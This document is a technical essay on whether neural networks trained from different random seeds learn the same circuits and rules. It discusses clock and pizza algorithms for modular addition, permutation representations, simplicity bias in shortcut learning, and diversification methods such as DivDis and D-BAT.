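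A prior over functions cannot explain why such networks differ, because it gives each function a single probability, however a network computes it. That would take a prior over circuits. The two kinds of prior are related by

P(f) = Σ P(c), summed over all the circuits c that compute f.

If half the seeds learn one circuit for f and half learn another, the two circuits may contribute equally to P(f). But P(f) could be large or small, so even the sharpest prior over functions is compatible with any split between circuits.

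### Adding angles

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. Hours on a clock work this way, with a modulus of 12. A three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1, because 10 + 3 = 13, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition with a modulus of 59. Each network receives the numbers as unrelated symbols and learns a position in space for each one. In many networks these positions form circles. On each circle the number a is at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/59 and k is a whole number called the frequency. With a frequency of 1, the numbers go round the circle in their usual order, and with other frequencies they go round in larger steps.

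Neel Nanda and colleagues had already reverse-engineered one algorithm that uses these circles, now known as the clock.

1. Place a and b on the circle.
2. Add their angles, using cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and the matching formula for sines.
3. Give each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest for the correct answer.

On a twelve-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, a full turn plus 30°, which is the position of 1. In step 2, the network must multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b, which a transformer can do with attention.

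### Averaging points

Zhong and colleagues found a second algorithm, called the pizza, in networks whose attention they held constant. It uses absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily, instead of multiplication.

1. Place a and b on the circle, as before.
2. Find the point halfway between them, and double its angle.
3. Score each possible answer by how well its position matches the doubled angle.

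The doubling makes all pairs with the same sum agree, as three pairs on the twelve-hour clock show.

| Pair | Angle of the midpoint | Distance from the centre | Doubled angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 15° | 0.97 | 30°, or 1 o'clock |
| 5 and 8 | 195° | 0.71 | 390° = 30°, or 1 o'clock |
| 10 and 3 | 15° | 0.26 | 30°, or 1 o'clock |

The network can double an angle t without multiplying because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The resulting score is approximately

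|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the clock's score. The first factor makes it hard to distinguish the sums of numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still get weak scores.

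Using several circles with different frequencies reduces this problem, because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from a pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, the pizza network scored 91.4% and a clock network scored 100%. The two intact networks gave identical answers, but they differed in their confidence on each pair and in which pairs they got wrong after circles were removed.

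### What decides which algorithm a network learns

Zhong and colleagues mixed constant attention with ordinary attention in varying proportions to find out when each algorithm appears. Networks learned the pizza algorithm when attention was mostly constant and the clock algorithm when it was mostly ordinary. The switch was fairly sharp, and wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to learn the clock. They suggest that extra width strengthens the other layers more than it strengthens attention. Some networks near the boundary may use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others.

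These runs varied the design along with the initial weights. The sharp boundary suggests that the design usually determines which circuit a network learns, and that the seed matters mainly near the boundary. However, the comparison covers only networks whose learned positions passed a strict test for circles. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed, and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work to analyze in detail.

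### Fifty seeds on permutations

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, held the design fixed and varied the seed. The main task was to combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging a set of objects. The network receives two of the 120 permutations of five objects and predicts the single permutation with the same effect as doing one after the other. Permutations and modular addition are both examples of mathematical groups.

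A representation of a group assigns each element a matrix, or grid of numbers, so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix of their combination. The simplest useful one for permutations is the sign representation, which assigns 1 to permutations made from an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. It therefore narrows the answer to half the possibilities. The standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices and distinguishes all 120 permutations. Including these two, there are six basic representations besides the trivial one.

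Chughtai and colleagues concluded that every network uses the same general method, which converts both inputs to matrices, multiplies them, and picks the output whose matrix best matches the product. In modular addition, each frequency is a separate representation, so the clock algorithm is a special case of this method.

Across 50 seeds, some features of the solution recurred and others varied.

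| Feature | Result across seeds |
|---|---|
| General method | The same |
| Sign representation | Among the most common, and consistently learned early |
| Standard representation | Among the most common |
| Another four-dimensional representation and two five-dimensional ones | Learned by some networks |
| Six-dimensional representation | Never learned |
| Number of representations | Usually two, sometimes more |

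The order in which networks learned the representations also varied. Chughtai and colleagues call this evidence for weak universality, meaning that networks share underlying principles, and against strong universality, which would require every network to learn the same features and circuits.

### Are the common circuits simpler?

Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to learn representations with smaller matrices more often, but found only a loose trend. The standard representation was more common than the other one with four-by-four matrices, which multiplies each standard matrix by the permutation's sign. The less common one performs better for a given total size of weights, so a preference for small weights would seem to favour it.

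Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, offer an explanation based on how many neurons each circuit needs. In their account, a circuit uses a set of points that the representation's matrices only shuffle among themselves, and it needs a neuron for every ordered pair of points. The smallest such set has 5 points for the standard representation and 10 for its rival, so their circuits need at least 25 and 100 neurons respectively. Ranking all the representations by the size of their smallest set also ranks them by how often networks learned them.

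This is good evidence that training prefers smaller circuits, although Wu and colleagues proposed the measure after the frequencies were known. The preference is not sharp if each neuron adds separately to the complexity. Even at one bit per neuron, a slope of 1 would make the smaller circuit 2^75 (about 4 × 10^22) times as probable as the larger one, which should then never appear in 50 seeds. But a short program could describe the one pattern that all 100 neurons follow, so the gap in program length may be only a few bits. A prior over circuits needs a suitable measure of complexity, just as a prior over functions does.

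Some differences between seeds look more like failures of optimization. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and found that 45 departed from their account in one of two ways. In one group, the neurons in a circuit lacked the shared direction that the account predicts. These networks had higher loss and larger weights than the networks that fit the account, which suggests they got stuck in a poor local minimum.

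### An exact tie

The choice of frequency in modular addition is a rare case in which the competing circuits are exactly equal in simplicity. With a modulus of 59, there are 29 distinct frequencies. Multiplying every number by the same nonzero constant d changes the frequencies but leaves the task the same, because d(a + b) = da + db. An untrained network contains no information about which symbol stands for which number, so there is no reason to expect it to learn one frequency rather than another.

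If a perfectly sharp prior over circuits favored a single best combination of, say, five frequencies, renumbering the inputs would turn that combination into 28 others that were just as good. Two runs would arrive at the same combination only about once in 29 tries, ignoring small effects from which pairs are left out of the training set. Different frequencies in different runs are therefore not evidence against a sharp prior, even one over circuits.

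*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how, in a simplified model of training, the initial weights determine which of several otherwise equivalent frequencies comes to dominate a neuron. The frequencies in a neuron develop independently of one another, and the one whose waves happen to start closest to the right alignment stays ahead throughout training.

The representations of permutations are not interchangeable in this way, which makes their variation across seeds more informative.

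### One algorithm or several?

Researchers also disagree about what these networks compute. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the permutation experiment with 128 networks and found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except for the sign representation. In their account, neurons test for simple facts about the combined permutation, such as whether it puts object 1 in fifth place. Twenty-five such facts are enough to identify any permutation of five objects.

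Whether two seeds count as different depends on which account one accepts. Stander and colleagues describe circuits from different runs that test for the same kind of fact but match different representations. They consider the circuits' behaviour identical, but under the matrix account the circuits are different. Wu and colleagues later found that each neuron has the properties both earlier teams had described, but that neither team had fully explained how the neurons work together.

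McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks, pizzas and networks without attention all use the same abstract algorithm for modular addition. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Either remainder alone would leave several candidates.

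In a network, each frequency supplies a looser clue of this kind. A neuron responds when the answer is in a group of numbers close together on that frequency's circle, and combining several frequencies singles out the right answer. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed for a clear margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their trained networks followed this pattern. In most settings, the researchers could also replace first-layer neurons with idealized waves without losing accuracy.

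The abstract algorithm begins by choosing frequencies at random. Two networks can therefore follow it exactly without having any frequency in common.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and deny that the clock and the pizza are different algorithms. They examined trained networks that Zhong and colleagues published, and found the pizza's midpoints in the supposed clock network too. They conclude that the pure clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They also trained each design with 100 random seeds. Networks with constant attention and those with ordinary attention both mostly formed a disc of midpoints in the first layer. A design that kept the two inputs separate formed a torus, the surface of a ring, which they regard as a fuller version of the same shape.

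Their measurements are partly consistent with the older view. They compared the two kinds of attention using a statistical distance that is zero for identical distributions. For the inputs that neurons respond to most strongly, the distance was 0.03, and the largest distance between any two designs was 0.29. But for one of the measures Zhong and colleagues used to separate clocks from pizzas, the distance was 0.78, and the largest was 1.35. The networks share a first step but differ in how their outputs depend on the two inputs.

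### Choosing a level of description

Whether seeds converge on modular addition depends on what one compares.

| What researchers compare | Do the networks agree? |
|---|---|
| Answers to all inputs | Yes |
| Abstract algorithm | Yes, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| Clock or pizza | Depends mainly on the design, and the distinction is disputed |
| Frequencies | No |
| Individual weights | No |

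The more general a description is, the more likely different networks are to share it. "It adds the two numbers" is true of every accurate network, so it isn't evidence of convergence. A shared description is informative only if an accurate network could have failed to fit it. The abstract algorithm meets this condition, because a network that memorized all 3,481 answers would be just as accurate without using a few frequencies.

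Language models raise the same issue. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares seeds of a two-layer transformer and of the smallest Pythia model. It argues that two seeds learn the same features, but that these point in different directions until one network's internal space is rotated to line up with the other's. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes earlier work on Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion weights, in which individual components changed during training while the overall algorithm stayed stable. It also describes a case where different wordings of one task led researchers to different circuits, so even one network may not have a single circuit for a task.

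Anyone who claims that seeds learn "different rules" should therefore specify what differs. The argument against a sharp simplicity prior is about functions, so the relevant differences are in the networks' answers. A clock network and a pizza network follow the same rule by that standard, so their differences are not evidence against the prior. In the grammar experiments the networks' answers differed, which would be evidence against the prior even if the networks shared an abstract algorithm.

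Researchers can't test a language model on every input, so two models with different mechanisms might agree on every input tested and disagree on others. Knowing the mechanisms could help researchers find where they disagree. For example, the formula for the pizza algorithm predicts that a network reduced to one circle will fail to add pairs of numbers that are nearly opposite on that circle, although the intact network adds them correctly.

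## Shared shortcuts and methods that train models to disagree

Two networks can use different circuits and still give identical answers. On some data sets, networks trained from different seeds give nearly identical answers to unfamiliar inputs, even though several rules fit the training data. Every run relies on the same shortcut and ignores other cues that also predict the label. Changing the seed did not produce a different solution, so researchers who wanted one had to change the training objective.

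### One threshold or four

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built data sets in which some features are simpler than others. Each example is a list of 50 numbers, or features, and belongs to one of two classes. Any one feature is enough to classify every example correctly. Shah and colleagues define a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces in a decision boundary that makes the best use of that feature. The first feature needs only one piece, a single threshold, because one class always has positive values and the other always has negative ones. Each of the other 49 features needs four, because its values fall into five bands that alternate between the classes.

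To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the test examples. Shuffling breaks the feature's link to the label and leaves everything else unchanged. They then measured how well the network still separated the classes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Simple feature | Complex features | Score after shuffling the simple feature | Score after shuffling all the complex features |
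|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | Five bands | 0.49 to 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Five bands | Seven bands | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Handwritten digit | Photograph of a vehicle | 0.50 to 0.52 | 1.00 |

In the last row, each image shows a handwritten digit with a small photograph, and a zero always appears with a car and a one with a truck. Each row covers several network designs, and networks of every design ignored the complex features completely. Shuffling those features did not even change the networks' confidence.

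The networks could learn the complex features. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature from the number lists, networks of the same design reached 100% accuracy using the banded features. The preference for the simple feature persisted when they changed the optimizer or activation function, added dropout or weight decay, or scaled the initial weights from a tenth to ten times their usual size.

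Even with one simple feature and 249 complex ones, the networks used only the simple one. This gives a rough lower limit on how strongly they prefer simple rules. Suppose each run samples a rule from a simplicity prior, and each complex feature supplies one alternative rule. If the simple rule were 249 times as probable as each alternative, half the runs would use a complex feature. The prior's slope times the complexity gap must therefore be well above log₂ 249, or about 8 bits.

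An ordinary slope is enough to explain that. A rule with four thresholds needs three more numbers than a rule with one, so at 8 bits per number the gap is 24 bits. At a slope of 1, the simple rule would then be about 17 million times as probable as any one alternative and 67,000 times as probable as all 249 together. The agreement between runs shows that the preference is strong when the gap is large, but not how strong it is when two rules are only a bit or two apart.

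### Ensembles that help and ensembles that do not

Shah and colleagues also trained ensembles on data whose features are equally simple. An ensemble combines the predictions of several independently trained networks, and it improves on its members only if they make different mistakes.

In one data set, all the features had five bands. The training set was small, and single networks got about 75% of new examples right. Networks with different seeds relied on different features, so an ensemble of five improved accuracy by roughly 15% and an ensemble of ten by roughly 20%.

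In the other data set, one feature needed a single threshold but was noisy, so a classifier using only that feature could get at most 75% right. The remaining features had seven bands and no noise. Every network relied on the noisy feature and misclassified the same examples. Ensembles of three, five and ten networks all stayed at 75% accuracy.

These two results support the near-tie explanation of disagreement between seeds, and they avoid its usual circularity because the experimenters set the complexity of the features. Runs spread across the features when these were equally complex, and all learned the same one when the gap in complexity was large. The result for exact ties is weak evidence about the prior, however, because the equally simple features are interchangeable, like the frequencies in modular addition, so runs would spread across them under any prior. Complexity gaps of one,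 two or three bits would be a harder test.

### Colour before shape

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, tested cues that people would recognize, using images of simple objects on a black background. In the training images, an object's colour, shape, size and orientation always vary together, so each predicts the label perfectly. The test images break these links. A network that has learned to go by colour, for instance, puts a small blue triangle in the same class as every other blue object.

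The researchers trained fully connected, convolutional and transformer networks, each kind from ten different starting points. All three kinds strongly preferred colour, and their answers matched the object's colour close to 100% of the time. With three classes, a network that uses only colour should match each of the other cues 33% of the time, as the fully connected networks and transformers did. The convolutional networks also made some use of size, shape and orientation.

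Scimeca and colleagues estimated each cue's complexity by the size of the smallest convolutional network that could learn to label the training images by that cue with less than 1% error. Colour needed about 1,200 weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even a network with 273,000 weights failed to learn orientation. The networks preferred the cues in the same order, starting with colour. The researchers explain this preference by the upper limit on a function's probability that Valle Pérez and colleagues applied to networks.

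Like prequential code length, this measure partly reflects how easily a network learns the rule, because a network counts as large enough only if training succeeds.

Two further experiments looked at how much of weight space each cue occupies. In the first, Scimeca and colleagues took networks that used a particular cue, randomly changed their weights and retrained them. Networks that had used colour returned to it even after large changes, while those that had used another cue gradually switched to colour as the changes grew.

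In the second experiment, they joined a colour-based network to an orientation-based one by a curved path along which the training loss stayed near zero. Networks along most of the path used colour, switching to orientation only near the orientation-based end. Both results suggest that colour-based solutions are more abundant, although a single path covers very little of a space with many thousands of dimensions.

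The preference was weaker on photographs of faces. Ethnicity, gender and age each predicted the label, and the networks tended to rely most on ethnicity and least on age. But no single cue explained the networks' answers, and Scimeca and colleagues suspect they also used an unlabelled cue.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations of extreme simplicity bias used partly artificial data because there was no general, rigorous definition of a feature. Attaching a digit to a photograph creates two features that are easy to tell apart, but an ordinary photograph contains many overlapping cues, so it may not have a well-defined "simplest feature".

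### Blending photographs

One way around this problem is to compare networks' answers without deciding in advance what the features are. In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) took three photographs at a time and blended them in different proportions. The blends form a plane in the space of possible images, and each network divides the plane into regions by label. Two networks' reproducibility score is the share of points in the plane that they label the same way. Somepalli and colleagues averaged this score over 500 planes, with 2,500 points in each.

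| Network | Agreement between runs | Accuracy on ordinary test images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 83.7% | 95.3% |
| VGG (convolutional) | 80.9% | 93.1% |
| Vision transformer | 75.1% | 75.5% |
| MLP-Mixer | 66.5% | 82.0% |

Runs of the same architecture divided the planes in similar ways. The convolutional architectures also resembled one another but differed substantially from the vision transformer and the MLP-Mixer. This fits the evidence from grammar and bracket tasks that the preferred solution depends on the architecture.

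High agreement on blended images is weak evidence that two networks follow the same rule. As an image of a frog fades into one of a car, the shape, colour and background change together, so a network that relies on shape and one that relies on background could change their answers at about the same point. Telling them apart would require images in which the cues conflict, like those Scimeca and colleagues used.

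Agreement depends on more than the prior. With the same ResNet-18 architecture, changing only the optimizer moved the agreement score between 79.8% and 87.2%. Agreement also varied with network width when Somepalli and colleagues gave 20% of the training images wrong labels. Runs agreed closely when the networks were very narrow or very wide, but agreement broke down at the width where networks could only just fit the training data.

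In *Neural Redshift*, adding units to each layer did not change the complexity of the functions computed by random networks. If that holds here too, the difficulty of fitting wrong labels with barely enough weights explains the drop in agreement better than a weaker preference for simplicity does. Networks trained from different seeds can therefore disagree widely for reasons that have little to do with the prior.

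### Penalizing similar gradients

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, developed a diversification method for data sets on which new seeds keep producing the same shortcut. It compares models by their input gradients. In the simplest case, a model's input gradient lists how much its highest class score would change if each pixel changed slightly, so the entries are large for the pixels that the model relies on. The method trains a collection of models together to minimize

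total loss = Σ (classification loss of model i) + λ × Σ (gradient of model i · gradient of model j).

The second sum runs over all pairs of models and all training examples. Each term multiplies the matching entries of the two models' gradients and adds up the results. A term is large if both models respond to the same pixels in the same way, and zero if they respond to entirely different pixels. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

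Teney and colleagues tested the method on collages of four small images: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. In the training collages, every part predicts the label. They made a separate test set for each part by randomizing the other three, so a model can beat 50% only by using the part that wasn't randomized. The next table gives the accuracy of the best model in each collection.

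| Training | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 independent seeds | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 8 models with the penalty | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| 32 models with the penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| 96 models with the penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| Trained on data where only this part is predictive | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

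Teney and colleagues repeated the experiment five times, for a total of 160 independent runs, and every run used the digit. The odds in favour of the digit are therefore at least about 53 to 1, at 95% confidence. Dropout and several standard penalties made almost no difference. Even with the new penalty, more models relied on the digit and the clothing than on the other two parts.

Simplicity may not be the only reason for this preference. The last row of the table shows that the four parts were not equally useful to these networks, which had only two hidden layers of 16 units and received shrunken images. When only the vehicle was predictive, they classified 68.7% of new collages correctly. A rule based on the digit therefore probably fits the training data much better than one based on the vehicle. Under the odds formula, this difference could produce complete agreement without any preference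 for simple rules. Shah and colleagues' number lists are cleaner evidence because the networks can reach perfect accuracy with each feature.

The gains were smaller on ordinary photographs. In one test, models had to recognize activities in unfamiliar places, such as climbing on ice after training on pictures of people climbing rocks. The best of 64 models scored 64.9% with independent seeds and 67.1% with the penalty. In another test, models had to recognize objects in an unfamiliar visual style, such as sketches. The best model's score, averaged over four styles, rose from 82.9% to 84.2%. Teney and colleagues used the correct test answers to pick the best model, so these figures are upper limits on what a practical selection method could achieve.

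An earlier version of the method trained the models one after another and penalized each new model for resembling the previous ones. It failed on the collages because each new model switched to different pixels of the same digit and never to another part of the image. The models were diverse by the gradient measure but all still classified collages by the digit, because a diversification method can only produce the kind of difference that its penalty measures.

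### Independent answers on unlabelled examples

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, compare models by their answers. Their method, DivDis, needs a second, unlabelled set of examples from the setting where the model will be used. They illustrate it with a training set in which all the cows stand on grass and all the camels stand on sand. A rule that classifies by animal and a rule that classifies by background both fit the training set, but they give different answers for a photograph of a cow in the desert, so the photograph can distinguish them without a label.

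DivDis trains one network with several heads. Each head is a separate final part that gives its own answer, and all the heads share the earlier layers. The method minimizes

total loss = Σ (classification loss of head i) + λ₁ × Σ (mutual information between heads i and j) + λ₂ × Σ (label imbalance of head i).

The first term makes every head fit the labelled data. The second term uses mutual information, which measures how much one head's answers on the unlabelled examples reveal about another's. The third term stops a head from giving the same label to every example.

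If training simply rewarded disagreement, one head could classify by background and a second could give the opposite answer on every unlabelled example, while still relying on the background. Penalizing the mutual information between the heads' answers prevents this. If two heads each choose "cow" half the time, their mutual information is 1 bit whether they always agree or always disagree. It is zero only when they agree on exactly half the examples, as unrelated answers would.

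In the second stage, DivDis finds the unlabelled examples on which the heads disagree most. A person labels a few of them, and DivDis keeps the head that classified the most of these correctly. The experiments usually used two heads and 16 labels, though in some a single label was enough. On Waterbirds, a collection of land and water birds shown mostly against matching backgrounds, DivDis improved accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background by more than 15%. On data where the misleading cue predicted every training label, DivDis with 4 labels from the new setting did better than two fine-tuning methods with 128.

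Lee and colleagues also trained 20 heads on a simple task, classifying points on a plane. The labelled points lay in two opposite quadrants, so many different straight lines could separate the classes. Together, the heads' boundaries spanned the range of lines that fit, so for a task this small, the method comes close to mapping all the available rules.

### Disagreeing with the first model

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, use a more direct penalty in a method called D-BAT. They train the first model in the ordinary way. The second must fit the same labelled data while disagreeing with the first on a set of unlabelled out-of-distribution examples. For two classes, its loss is

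classification loss + α × Σ −log(p₁(0) × p₂(1) + p₁(1) × p₂(0)).

Here p₁(0) is the first model's probability for class 0, and the other terms follow the same pattern. The expression inside the logarithm is the chance that the two models would disagree if we sampled a class from each model's probabilities. If both models give class 1 a probability of 90%, that chance is 18% and the penalty is 1.71. If the second model instead gives class 0 a probability of 90%, the chance rises to 82% and the penalty falls to 0.20.

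Pagliardini and colleagues illustrate the effect with a crowned crane. The first model recognizes the bird by a simple feature that also appears in a picture of a porcupine. The second model has to disagree with the first about the porcupine, so it needs a different feature, such as the beak or the red throat pouch. In a small test based on Shah and colleagues' number lists, the first model separated the classes with one straight line, and the second learned the more complex boundary.

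D-BAT trains its models in sequence because Pagliardini and colleagues found that training them together was unstable, whereas Teney and colleagues found the opposite. The methods' different penalties may explain this. On the collages, switching to another pixel of the same digit changes a model's gradient but hardly changes its answers, so the switch would do little to reduce D-BAT's penalty.

### Dependence on the unlabelled examples

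DivDis and D-BAT both reward finding a second cue, but only if the unlabelled examples contain the right mixture. Suppose one model follows the animal and another follows the background, each with 90% confidence. The penalty for this pair depends on how often animal and background conflict in the unlabelled photographs. The figures below are calculated from the two formulas, assuming both labels are equally common.

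| Share of photographs where the cues conflict | DivDis penalty (bits) | D-BAT penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.32 | 1.71 |
| 25% | 0.08 | 1.34 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.96 |
| 100% | 0.32 | 0.20 |

DivDis penalizes this pair least when half the photographs show a conflict. If all of them do, the penalty is as large as if the two models always agreed. D-BAT works best when every photograph shows a conflict. With fewer conflicts, it pushes the second model to disagree even on photographs where both cues point to the same label, such as a cow on grass. The second model may then learn an odd compromise instead of the other rule.

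Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, confirmed this sensitivity in experiments. Each method worked best with a particular distribution of unlabelled data and could perform much worse away from it. They also found that diversification alone was not enough for good generalization, and that training more models did not solve these problems in practice. Larger collections of models did help on Teney and colleagues' collages, but the useful cues there occupied separate parts of the image.

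A failed search for a second rule is weak evidence about the prior. If DivDis or D-BAT finds none, the data may have no second rule that the network can learn, or the unlabelled examples may have been unsuitable.

### Existence and frequency

If training models to disagree produces a second rule that fits the training data, then the data were ambiguous for that kind of network. But this does not show how often ordinary training would find the second rule. A penalty on agreement might produce that rule reliably even if only one ordinary run in a million would reach it. The mix of rules in a diversified collection does not measure this either, because the penalty pushes the models to differ.

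Measuring how often networks learn each rule requires ordinary training runs. On the collages, none of the 160 such runs learned an alternative to the digit. On some of the grammar data, none of 50 seeds learned the hierarchical rule, although the same kind of network learned it from other data. In such cases the alternative exists but is rare, and training more seeds would be a very inefficient way to find it.

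The need for a penalty is therefore indirect evidence of a strong preference on these data sets. It also counts against treating the wide spread among the BERT runs as typical, since seeds seemed to make little difference on the digit and vehicle data.

Neither group of experiments is a fair sample of tasks. Studies of variation favour tasks on which runs differ, and people who develop diversification methods need data on which runs agree, since otherwise they could just train several seeds and pick the best. The share of published data sets on which seeds disagree therefore reflects researchers' interests more than how often seeds disagree in general.

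The two groups of results are compatible with a single prior of moderate slope. The shortcuts that all runs share usually rely on much simpler features than their rivals do, such as one threshold instead of four, or colour instead of orientation. Where runs split, the gap in simplicity may be small, or nobody has measured it. Adding more copies of the complex feature to Shah and colleagues' data could help estimate how strongly training prefers simpler features. If half the runs switched to a complex feature once the data contained N copies, the slope times the gap would be about log₂ N. Because 249 copies had no effect, the experiment might need to start with a smaller gap.

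### Simplest, or first to be learned

Runs might agree on a shortcut even if training has no preference for simple functions. Gradient descent may learn the fastest feature first and then have too little error left to learn another, as in Hebbar and Hubinger's picture of high path dependence. If the same feature is fastest from every starting point, all the runs will agree. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) cites several studies in which training learned simple functions before more complex ones, so the fastest feature will often be a simple one. Even then, the runs would agree because of learning speed, and the final function need not be the simplest that fits the data.

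A theorem by Shah and colleagues shows how this can happen in a small network trained on data with two useful features. The first feature is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. The second is 0 for one class and randomly 1 or −1 for the other. The second feature identifies the class perfectly, but its average is zero in both classes. Early in training, examples where it is 1 and examples where it is −1 push its weights in opposite directions and nearly cancel out. All the examples push the first feature's weights in a consistent direction from the start. Shah and colleagues proved that the network soon classifies almost all new examples correctly while the weights on the second feature have hardly changed.

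Their experiment with noisy data separates speed from simplicity more clearly. One feature needed only a single threshold but carried no information about 10% of the examples, so a rule based on it alone would be right 95% of the time. Each of the other 49 features had seven bands and allowed perfect accuracy. The researchers trained networks of six sizes on 40,000 examples, trying 180 combinations of training settings for each size. The best networks still relied on the noisy feature and got about 95% of new examples right.

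On the training examples, however, networks of five of the six sizes scored at least 99.5%. A threshold on the noisy feature would have got about 2,000 of those examples wrong, so the networks must have memorized most of the exceptions. This makes the complete function they learned very long to describe. A seven-band rule needs only five more thresholds than the noisy rule, or perhaps 40 bits at 8 bits each. The noisy feature carries no information about the labels of about 4,000 examples, and storing those labels takes thousands of bits.

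The networks agreed on a function far from the simplest one that fits the data. This is strong evidence against the combination of a sharp prior based on program length and training that follows it, even though all the runs relied on the same feature. Agreement between runs supports such a prior only if the shared function is the simplest available, and researchers need to check the whole function, including any memorized exceptions.

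Another experiment by Shah and colleagues suggests that speed is not the whole explanation either. They trained a network on seven-band features alone until it classified perfectly, then replaced one feature it did not use with a single-threshold feature and continued training. The network started to use the simple feature as well, even though its original rule already worked. If the order of learning decided everything, it should have kept that rule unchanged.

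Shah and colleagues also started training from mixtures of this network's weights and random weights. When at least half the mixture was random, the trained network relied only on the simple feature. They note that the original network may have changed because its loss was not quite zero at the start, which would have left some error for the new feature to reduce.

The starting point therefore mattered only when it was already close to a solution based on bands. Ordinary random weights are never that close, which could be why changing the seed has no effect here. Scimeca and colleagues' networks behaved similarly, keeping a less preferred cue after small changes to their weights and switching to colour after large ones.

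Both kinds of result fit the idea that simple features are quick to learn and also occupy more of weight space. Researchers could separate these two effects by comparing trained networks with random networks that fit the same data, which is also the most direct test for path dependence. On a small version of the number lists, shuffling would show which features the random networks used. If nearly all of them used the single-threshold feature, the prior alone could explain the shared shortcut. If they were divided between the features while the trained networks still all used the simple one, the agreement would have to come from how gradient descent learns.
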